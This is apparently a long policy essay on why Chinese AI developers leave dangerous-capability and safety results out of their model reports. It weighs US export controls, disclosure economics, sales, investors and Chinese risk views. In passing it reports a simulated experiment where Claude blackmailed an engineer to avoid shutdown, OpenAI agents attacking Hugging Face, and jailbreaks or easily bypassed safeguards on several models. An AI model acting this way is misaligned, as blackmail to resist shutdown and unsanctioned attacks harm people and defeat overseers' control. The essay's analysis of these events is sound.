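| Company | What the US government did | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Put ten of its entities on the Entity List in January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research |
| DeepSeek | A panel approved a listing, but the administration had held off as of June 2026 | Contributing to China's military and intelligence services |
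| Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Moved to list it in November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users |

The US government explained its listing of Zhipu in a single sentence about military modernisation, which mentioned no model or test result (Federal Register, 2025). The listing covers everything subject to US export rules, and officials refuse licences by default.

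The procedure does give companies a reason to be careful about what they publish. Officials need "specific and articulable facts" to list a company, and a published test showing that a model can write cyberattacks might count as one. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A company listed because of its own test results may therefore find it hard to get off the list.

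DeepSeek has the most obvious reason to worry. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) attributes DeepSeek's proposed listing to alleged military ties and connects the delay to a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

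Alibaba's case is about hardware. Commerce listed Apex together with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that the US government has investigated for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Commerce gave the risk of diversion as its reason. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

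The broader chip rules work in a similar way. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The licence requirement depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer, and a Chinese company's safety results don't obviously affect it.

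Officials may still weigh model abilities in private, since it is easier to argue that a company helps the Chinese military if its models are good. But the evidence against the company would then be its general reputation for strong AI, which Chinese developers work hard to build.

### The Fable 5 directive

The clearest case of evidence about a model's abilities leading to export restrictions involves an American company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement also covered access by foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

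The government didn't publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), so most of what the public knows about the reason for the directive comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence sound weak. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

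If Anthropic's account is right, officials can act quickly on a single demonstration without publicly explaining why. A Chinese company, which has far less support in Washington, might decide never to give them anything similar.

But the case is an imperfect guide to what a Chinese company faces. The directive stopped foreigners from using an American product, and Commerce has no comparable power to recall a Chinese model from a server in Singapore. It would have to restrict the developer's access to chips or Americans' use of the model. Silence also wouldn't have helped Anthropic much, because the trigger was apparently a jailbreak that somebody else reported. And American companies kept disclosing bad news afterwards. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that by October, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the public about several security incidents involving their own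 agents.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while the administration was still debating what to do about Fable 5. Officials and lawmakers feared that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. They feared what the Chinese state might do with a strong model, so a company can't do much to calm them by leaving a weapons test out of its report.

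### Why silence should look like bad news

Even if officials would punish a bad result, hiding it helps a company only if officials don't assume the worst when nothing is published. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers who know the quality of their goods and companies that know their own finances. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that companies tend to disclose their results if they can't lie about them and publishing costs nothing.

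Suppose every company has tested its model, and each result has a "reassurance value" between 0 (alarming) and 1 (harmless), with all values equally likely. Officials can't see a result unless the company publishes it, so they assume a silent company's value is the average for all silent companies.

If nobody publishes, officials rate every company at the average, 0.5. Companies above 0.5 are underrated, so they publish. The remaining silent companies average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and officials can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

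Writing about V3.2 in Transformer in December 2025, Shakeel Hashim argued that DeepSeek's lack of openness about testing strengthens the case for chip controls, because if China can't be trusted to act responsibly, the United States should do as much as possible to stop its AI development. Hashim is a journalist and doesn't set policy, but his argument shows that a company's silence can invite controls.

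### When silence can last

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some companies stay silent if publishing has a cost, and Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some also stay silent if outsiders can't be sure the companies have anything to publish.

If publishing has a cost *c*, a company of value *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing. If every company below *t* stays silent, a silent company gets the group's average, *t*/2. These amounts are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so companies below 2*c* stay silent. For example, if the cost is 0.2, companies below 0.4 stay silent and officials treat them all as 0.2. A company at 0.3 would get only 0.1 by publishing, which is less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent, while a company at 0.5 would get 0.3 and so publishes.

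In this model, every company that publishes bears the cost, even one with excellent results. Washington's alarm at a bad result isn't part of that cost, because the model already counts it in the result's low reassurance value. Export controls would be such a cost only if publishing even a reassuring result on weapons risk brought trouble, perhaps because any chapter on weapons draws officials' attention to the company. That is possible, but it is a stronger claim than the claim that officials punish bad results.

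Uncertainty about whether a company ran the test fits the Chinese case better. Suppose that publishing is free but each company has only an even chance of having run the test. Officials know that half of the companies have nothing to publish and that the average value for this half is 0.5, but they can't tell these companies from those hiding a result below *t*. The average for all silent companies is therefore (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*). Setting this equal to *t* gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A company whose test shows a value below 0.41 can therefore stay silent and be taken for one that never tested.

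The chance that companies test affects how much concealment to expect:

| Chance that a company ran the test | Share of tested companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 11% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |

The sceptical co-author put the chance that DeepSeek had run the test below one in five. If that were true of Chinese developers in general, about nine in ten silent companies would have no result to hide. Companies can conceal results most easily where people expect little testing, but few companies there have results to conceal, so concealment can explain only a small part of the silence. The two reasons for silence can also combine. If each company had an even chance of having run the test and disclosure had a cost of 0.2, about 63% of the companies that ran it would stay silent.

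These numbers only illustrate the logic, since nobody knows the real distribution of results. Two of the model's assumptions are also doubtful here.

The first assumption is that companies can't lie. Anyone can check a claim that a model scores well on a public benchmark, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 on one set of science questions. A claim that a model can't help make a weapon is much harder to check, because the developer may not have tried hard enough to get that help from the model. American officials who distrust Chinese companies might dismiss a clean result. The House Homeland Security Committee found in its report that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If officials wouldn't believe a clean result, companies have no reason to publish it, and silence wouldn't mean that the result was bad.

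The second is that somebody is paying attention. Under the theory, most Chinese companies should publish the content scores from their filings, since outsiders know the scores exist and releasing them would involve little effort or risk. Most don't. The most likely reason is that few readers hold the omission against them. If companies can leave out harmless results without penalty, they may not need a strategic reason to leave out others.

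### What officials can find out for themselves

A company can't hide what outsiders can measure, and they can measure a good deal about an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service or asking for the company's help.

CAISI also works quickly:

| Model | Release | CAISI's published assessment | Days between |
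|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report published by the news site Huxiu.

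A developer that says nothing about its model's hacking ability, then, gains a few weeks at most. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with no results on cyberattack or safeguards. Three weeks later, CAISI reported that the model was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, and that it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

Silence could be more useful to a company on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. It assessed the model's willingness to answer and the level of detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A company that ran a serious trial with human participants would know something that CAISI's published reports don't contain, but there is almost no sign that any Chinese developer has run one. Outsiders also have some evidence already, since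 the same think tank report cites a score of 38.6% for DeepSeek's R1 on a virology test, above a human average of 22.6%.

### What companies advertise anyway

A company that feared American controls would presumably try to look less capable, but DeepSeek's own report on V4 made the American lead look smaller than the US government's tests did. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 scored about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found an eight-month gap using its own set of tests, some of them not public.

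In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts conversations in Washington in which several people called for stricter export controls so that the United States would be further ahead. She found that nobody could say how large a lead would be enough, and she argues that these calls depend more on a general fear of losing the race than on benchmark results. If she is right, a company that claims to have nearly caught up with the American frontier gains little by hiding a weapons test.

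A company worried about export controls could still rationally publish high coding and mathematics scores while withholding weapons results. High scores on coding and mathematics attract customers, which may be worth some political risk, but weapons results add risk without attracting customers. This explanation is weaker for hacking results, because some Chinese companies publish those too.

Moonshot is a good test case because the House committees had named it in April 2026. In October it announced a hacking score of 81 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, up from 33 for the previous model, and on 5 November it released the weights. A company that mainly wanted to avoid Washington's attention wouldn't have published the score. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave the model the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and noted that it refused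 no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing dangerous material from the training data, and it argued that releasing the model would spread the means of defence instead of concentrating them in a few companies.

DeepSeek has also published results that make it look bad. Its *Nature* paper, which reported R1's poor jailbreak results, came out in the same month as CAISI's 94% figure, and an American official building a case against the company could have used either. In 2026, the year an American panel approved listing the company, DeepSeek published an unusually frank account of its agents' misbehaviour.

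### Z.ai, which was already listed

If companies stay silent to avoid being put on the Entity List, a company already on it should have less reason to keep quiet. Z.ai is on the list, and its survey answers and its hacking scores for GLM-5.3 show that it is more open than some of its Chinese peers, as the export-control explanation predicts.

The difference is small, however. Z.ai's overall score in the July 2026 index was barely above Alibaba's. Two months before GLM-5.3, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any cyber or safeguards results. It was on the Entity List both times, so the listing can't explain why it became more open. CAISI's July assessment may have left Z.ai less to protect, because it had already made public how good the company's models were at hacking. Or Z.ai may have wanted credit for GLM-5.3 because it was a better model.

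The listing may also have done less harm than the explanation implies. In January 2025 Zhipu said it would have no substantial impact on the business, and American rules already kept the most advanced chips from the company, according to TechCentral (2025). Zhipu had reason to play down the harm. But by July 2026, six months after Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, its market value had risen roughly tenfold to $65 billion, according to CAISI. Other developers could see that a company under these restrictions could still raise money and release leading models.

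Z.ai still has something to lose. American politicians could stop federal agencies or companies from using its models, and the Commerce Department could make it harder to rent chips abroad, so Z.ai would have reason to hide a frightening biological result. The comparison with one company on the Entity List can't show whether Z.ai is relatively open because it has less at stake or because the motive for silence was always weak.

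### No admission from a developer

In the statements discussed here, no company gives American export controls as a reason for withholding a test. When the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, the company replied that it had always developed AI with high safety standards and transparency, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. Alibaba's reply in 2026 was about chips. The experts who explained DeepSeek's secrecy in September 2025 talked about Chinese regulators, investors and market confidence.

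The lack of an admission is weak evidence against the motive. A company hiding results from Washington would also hide its reason, because admitting it would alert officials to the results. Better evidence would be an internal document or a former employee's account of a decision to withhold a particular result because of the Entity List.

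## Does leaving risk out help sell models?

The commercial explanation is that a company writes a technical report partly to win users, so it writes about what users care about. In a stronger version, a chapter on hazards hurts the company because it frightens business customers, leads critics to call for the weights to be withheld, and requires testing that delays the release while competitors bring out their models. In a weaker version, the chapter just earns the company nothing. Neither version depends on companies testing in secret or fearing American officials.

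If warnings drive customers away, we would expect companies to leave them out even when the results are ready, and to lose business if they publish them. If customers don't care about warnings, a company might still publish one when it sees some other advantage.

### What customers choose a model for

Chinese models are cheap. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offers coding and agent skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Open weights also protect users from losing access, because nobody can take a downloaded model away. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 shortly after the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the article lists such restrictions among the reasons open-weight models are becoming more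 attractive.

High scores also attract attention quickly. The Wire China reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard within a day of K3's release.

A model that rarely refuses requests can also be easier to sell. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. A developer that advertised strict refusals might lose customers like this one. That gives companies a commercial reason to train models to refuse less, but they could still measure what those models can do.

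Foreign businesses matter to Chinese developers as customers. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in January 2026 that selling to businesses only within China is very difficult, so many teams go overseas, according to the transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He thought American companies were more willing to pay. Those companies are also used to receiving system cards from American suppliers, so a safety chapter should help a Chinese developer a little in selling to them.

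Businesses that run a model themselves have a particular use for safety results because, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, they have to handle access controls, monitoring and red-teaming on their own. But they mostly need to know whether an attacker could hijack their agents, whether the model leaks data, and whether it will embarrass them in front of their customers. If a stranger uses another copy of the model to make a pathogen, the harm falls on people who never bought anything. This is an externality, so no single customer has much reason to pay for a weapons test.

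This is the best argument for the commercial explanation. It applies in any country, so it also fits Mistral. It explains less well why results on agent security are missing, since customers could use them.

### GLM-5.2 after the bad results

After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, others published what its documents had left out. The nonprofit SaferAI tested the model on offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology tasks, whose answers could serve medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was within a few months of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

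Because of those refusals, Opus 4.7 has no complete hacking score, so the claim that GLM-5.2 trails it by a few months probably rests on a partial run or on results from elsewhere. But government testers reached a similar estimate. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the same on its narrower hacking tasks. The biology result has less support, because CAISI checked only how willingly and in how much detail the model answered.

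SaferAI representative Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". This policy view is a reason to read SaferAI's conclusions with some care, but CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build working attacks.

Such findings did not deter Mistral, a European company that sells mainly to businesses, from offering Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 8 July 2026, CAISI, part of the US government, published its assessment of how readily the model helped with attacks. Mistral began offering the model to its own customers on 6 August, without modifying it, according to its catalogue entry *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). Mistral also added GLM-5.3, which Z.ai itself had presented as dangerous, and now directs customers to it.

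The reseller's case is evidence against the claim that a published warning ruins a model's sales, but one reseller isn't the whole market. Mistral has argued that defenders need models that refuse less. Some banks or hospitals may have read the CAISI assessment and chosen another model.

The delay is easier to measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, about a quarter of that interval. Hosts can also drop models quickly. Mistral's catalogue lists GLM-5.2 for deprecation on 29 September, less than eight weeks after the model was added.

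The delay did not stop Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from becoming the most capable open-weight model for hacking tasks, according to the US standards institute NIST. A company also needs far less than two weeks to publish results it already has. The pace of releases could therefore explain why companies skip slow tests, such as trials with human participants, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out scores they already have.

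### Danger as an advertisement

Some Chinese commentators think safety reports help American companies sell models. LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, made this argument shortly before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Its main example is an experiment that Anthropic published around the launch of Claude Opus 4. Claude managed a fictional company's email and learned that an engineer was about to shut Claude down and was having an affair. By LeiTech's account, Claude chose blackmail in 84% of runs. News outlets around the world covered the story, and LeiTech thinks readers concluded that Claude must be very advanced.

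LeiTech reads OpenAI's reports in the same way. OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" risk for weapons in 2024 and GPT-5 a "high" risk in 2025, and LeiTech compares the rising ratings to software version numbers. LeiTech also treats OpenAI's report that red-teamers spent over 1,000 hours marking dangerous conversations about biology as a boast that the model needed so much guarding.

The article also compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a smartphone benchmark app. AnTuTu was useful until manufacturers began tuning their phones to run faster when they detected the app. By then, a manufacturer that refused to run the test seemed to be hiding a weak phone, and LeiTech argues that large AI companies without safety reports now face the same suspicion.

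The evidence for this is thin. LeiTech's main evidence is that the reports come out with the products. But a careful company would also publish at launch, because a warning months later is little use to people who have already adopted the model, so the timing can't show whether the motive is marketing or caution. LeiTech gives no sales figures or customer surveys, and it makes some factual errors, such as attributing Adobe's image generator Firefly to Google DeepMind.

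This account is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour could count as marketing, including warning about a product and refusing to sell it. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos hacking model, which presumably costs it sales, but LeiTech could reply that scarcity is good advertising.

LeiTech makes a better point when it complains that nobody writes a 120-page report about telephone fraud with cloned voices, fake reviews that contaminate chatbots' sources, or biased recruitment software. These harms are already common, while the blackmail was a simulation. A Chinese company whose customers and journalists think this way would gain little at home from a chapter on weapons.

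### Why Chinese companies advertised only hacking

If warnings about danger help sell models, Chinese companies had a commercial reason to publish American-style safety reports, and in August 2026 Z.ai more or less did. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Its launch announcement included a warning about the model, the two-week delay, the hacking scores and a promise of an "open shield" for the world. LeiTech describes a similar combination of frightening claims and product launches.

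GLM-5.3 could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic later found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In a similar but not identical assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios.

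The precautions look less impressive. Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had refused none of its offensive tasks, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could bypass the safeguards. A sceptic could conclude that the two-week delay was mostly publicity. But Z.ai may have tried to make the safeguards work and failed, since nobody knows a reliable way to build them into weights that other people can retrain.

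Advertising danger is also riskier for an open-weight developer. A company that sells access can say its model is dangerous and that it therefore controls who uses it. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people used or changed them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

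Open-weight developers therefore have a commercial reason, which closed developers lack, to say little about danger. That reason is only moderately strong, since Moonshot announced a hacking score in October, two months after Z.ai drew this reaction, and still released the weights.

Companies also have little to advertise when a model trails the frontier. That may be why Z.ai publicised GLM-5.3's hacking ability but not GLM-5.2's. Announcing in June that GLM-5.2 was as dangerous as an American model from February would mainly have shown customers that it was behind.

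Hacking ability has obvious buyers, such as security teams that want to find flaws before attackers do. Biological ability has buyers too, among drug companies and laboratories, so a Chinese developer could in principle have presented a biology result as proof of scientific skill. None of the main Chinese developers has done so in the way that OpenAI has, with tests that experts designed to show what an attacker could achieve. They may have had no such results to advertise, and the commercial explanation doesn't show that any of them ran these tests and then left the results out because they wouldn't help sales.

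### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Investors have more reason than customers to ask how a company's choices affect its income. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a closed meeting with investors that lasted three hours and 44 minutes, and a transcript spread online in July. 李 and 温 (2026), who summarized the transcript for a Chinese business newspaper in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed with one of DeepSeek's investors that it was genuine.

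Liang told them that releasing weights does no harm to DeepSeek's business as long as its profits stay modest. The company sets its API prices so that newly bought equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold return. (That fits equipment that lasts about five years, or six periods of ten months.) His argument works roughly like this:

- Suppose that serving the model costs DeepSeek 1 unit, and DeepSeek charges 6.
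- Another company can download the weights and offer the same service, but it runs the model less efficiently, so its cost may be 20. It can't match DeepSeek's price.
- If DeepSeek charged 100, the other company could charge 50 and take the customers.

Liang also said that DeepSeek could double its prices without losing much usage, so by his own account it gives up income on purpose.

This weakens one part of the commercial explanation. A frank warning might lead to calls for DeepSeek to withhold a model's weights. But if openness neither adds to nor subtracts from revenue at these prices, DeepSeek could comply, keep selling access, and lose little money. It would lose goodwill among developers, which Liang values, as he also argued that openness helps an AI company succeed. He wanted money from the people he was talking to, so he had a motive to make openness sound harmless to revenue. Other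 companies may not share DeepSeek's cost advantage. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to make money from the popularity of open models, and judged their long-term viability uncertain.

Liang said that discussing business models had been a waste of time throughout the past three years, and that DeepSeek had once not even wanted to maintain its service for ordinary users, but they refused to leave. If so, fear of losing customers can't have had much influence on V4's report. Outside investors also have less power over Liang than the size of DeepSeek's financing suggests. He supplied 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) himself, according to a Chinese account of the deal translated by Sinocism (2026).

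Liang said Zhipu's openness felt forced compared with DeepSeek's. He is a competitor, but Zhipu, now Z.ai, does have public shareholders and enterprise customers to satisfy. If commercial pressure made companies hide risks, Z.ai should disclose less than DeepSeek. Instead, it has disclosed somewhat more, including its hacking scores and its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Commercial pressure may sometimes encourage disclosure, at least when the result is impressive.

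News reports differ on how firmly Liang committed himself to open weights:

| Account | What Liang said about the most advanced models |
|---|---|
| Reuters, in Hong Kong's *The Standard* | DeepSeek is "likely" to keep them open |
| 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news service | They will "most probably" be open (大概率) |
| *Argumenty i Fakty*, a Russian newspaper, citing Russian retellings | Openness is an unshakeable principle, even for the strongest models |

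The first two come from The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek梁文鋒：將長期投入AGI，商業收益最大化非現時目標* (2026). They are more reliable because they agree with each other and 經濟通 gives the hedge in Chinese. Argumenty i Fakty used the stronger wording to argue that DeepSeek's December policy, which lets it withhold weights it considers too risky, contradicted its founder. With the hedge included, the policy departs less from what he said.

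Neither Hong Kong account of the meeting mentions weapons or misuse. Both are short summaries of a transcript of about 34,000 characters, so the editors may have left out any discussion of them. Both do include Liang's views on computing power, which he regards as the company's biggest constraint.

### What a stock exchange requires

Z.ai and MiniMax have had to tell investors about risk more formally in their Hong Kong listing documents. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) promotes Z.ai as the world's first listed company devoted to artificial general intelligence. Hong Kong law requires companies selling shares to the public to give investors enough information to judge the shares, and directors can be liable for misleading omissions. Technical reports have no such requirement, so their writers can leave out whatever they like.

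The two documents also serve different readers. A listing document has to cover dangers that could cost shareholders money, such as a fine for forbidden content, US sanctions, or a ban after somebody misuses a model. It has to cover harm to other people only if that harm could eventually cost the company money. Even a thorough risk section could therefore leave out whether a model helps people make weapons, because the exchange requires companies to describe their business risks, not to test their products.

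If a company warned about misuse or loss of control in a listing document but not in its technical reports, it could hardly claim that the danger had never occurred to it. But the warning would be weak evidence that the company took the danger seriously, and even weaker evidence that it had tested for it. Lawyers routinely add remote risks to these documents because an unnecessary warning does little harm, while a missing one can lead to a lawsuit.

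Going public did not quickly make Z.ai's technical reporting more thorough. The company released GLM-5.2 without safety results about five months after the listing. The omission apparently didn't trouble shareholders much, since its market value had risen a lot by July.

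## Do Chinese developers think the risks are smaller?

A developer that thinks catastrophic risks are remote, or that its own models are too weak to add to them, has little reason to test. Either belief would explain the missing tests even if regulators, Washington and customers had no influence.

It is hard to know whether Chinese developers hold these beliefs, partly because most Chinese statements about extreme risk come from other people. Scientists have warned about human extinction, and official advisers have ranked loss of control against other problems, but neither group decides what a company tests before releasing a model.

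### Scientists

In May 2024 *Science* published an article on managing extreme AI risks, co-written by three senior figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded the university's institute for AI industry research; and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the government. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, were also co-authors, according to 清华大学公共管理学院's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

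Yao and Zhang had already started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, from 17 to 19 April 2026, London. The London participants signed a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse, in which they warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Five days after the meeting ended, DeepSeek released V4 with no published test of either danger. DeepSeek had probably finished its report by then, so the timing doesn't show that it ignored the statement, but the scientists were worried about models much like V4.

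The most persistent Chinese voice on these risks is Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and was one of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans (人民日报, 2026). Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its replies and training it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng said this method would probably fail with superintelligence and that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an English version of the interview, introduced with the October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that in July he told the World Peace Forum in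 Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction.

On 30 September he took the argument to Party officials, in an article for *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Central Party School publishes to educate them. Colville lists his demands:

- Nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it safely.
- Developers should build security into the foundations of the technology.
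- Humans should stay involved in any recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own intelligence.
- People should avoid putting AI into every part of life.
- Government, industry, universities and the public should each know their role in AI safety.
- Countries should agree on red lines and keep to them.

Zeng cited the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic have had controlling their agents. He warned that if countries keep putting competition ahead of governance, AI's "Chernobyl moment" is only a matter of time. Colville thinks many of these ideas will be new to the officials who read them. But Weng Chunlu had already built a theory of AI safety around the Chernobyl comparison in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), while a doctoral student at the school.

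Some Chinese scholars outside computer science are also concerned. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, has warned that models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

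Chinese researchers also work on the technical problems. In its 2024 report *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI, a Beijing group that promotes AI safety, counted nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month with substantial Chinese authorship over the previous six months, up from six a month in the period before that. Most of the 11 leading groups it identified were in universities. One belonged to a developer, ByteDance, but Concordia noted that the researchers who did that work were based in the United States.

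Some of this research covers the tests that company reports leave out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updates Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of frontier risks. The laboratory has worked on seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. A Chinese company that wanted to run such tests in 2026 would have found methods, and people who knew how to use them, in China.

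However, the prominent statements come from a small group of people. Yao is involved in the *Science* article, the international dialogues and the association described below, and Zeng in most of the rest. The statements are therefore much weaker evidence of a common view than the same number by different people would be.

### Official advisers

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, has come closest to an official ranking of these risks. Its 58-page report of November 2025 sorts AI risks by how severe they are, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the result:

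| Priority | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly mild, but likely and based on mature technology | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in highly general AI |
| Low | Limited in scope or still experimental | Applications at the proof-of-concept stage |

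CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But the ranking is harder to defend than it looks, because a very severe risk can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. Suppose that a data leak is certain and causes 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause 100,000 units. The expected harms are 1 and 100. To rank the leak higher, CAICT would have to think that the chance of losing control was far smaller than 1 in 1,000, or that governments can't yet do much about the risk. The low score for technological maturity suggests that the second reason played a part.

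The ranking also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Later that month Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, wrote on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He also quoted the French-American researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong observed that even if everything an AI says is safe, its actions taken together may not be, which is almost exactly the weakness of content tests.

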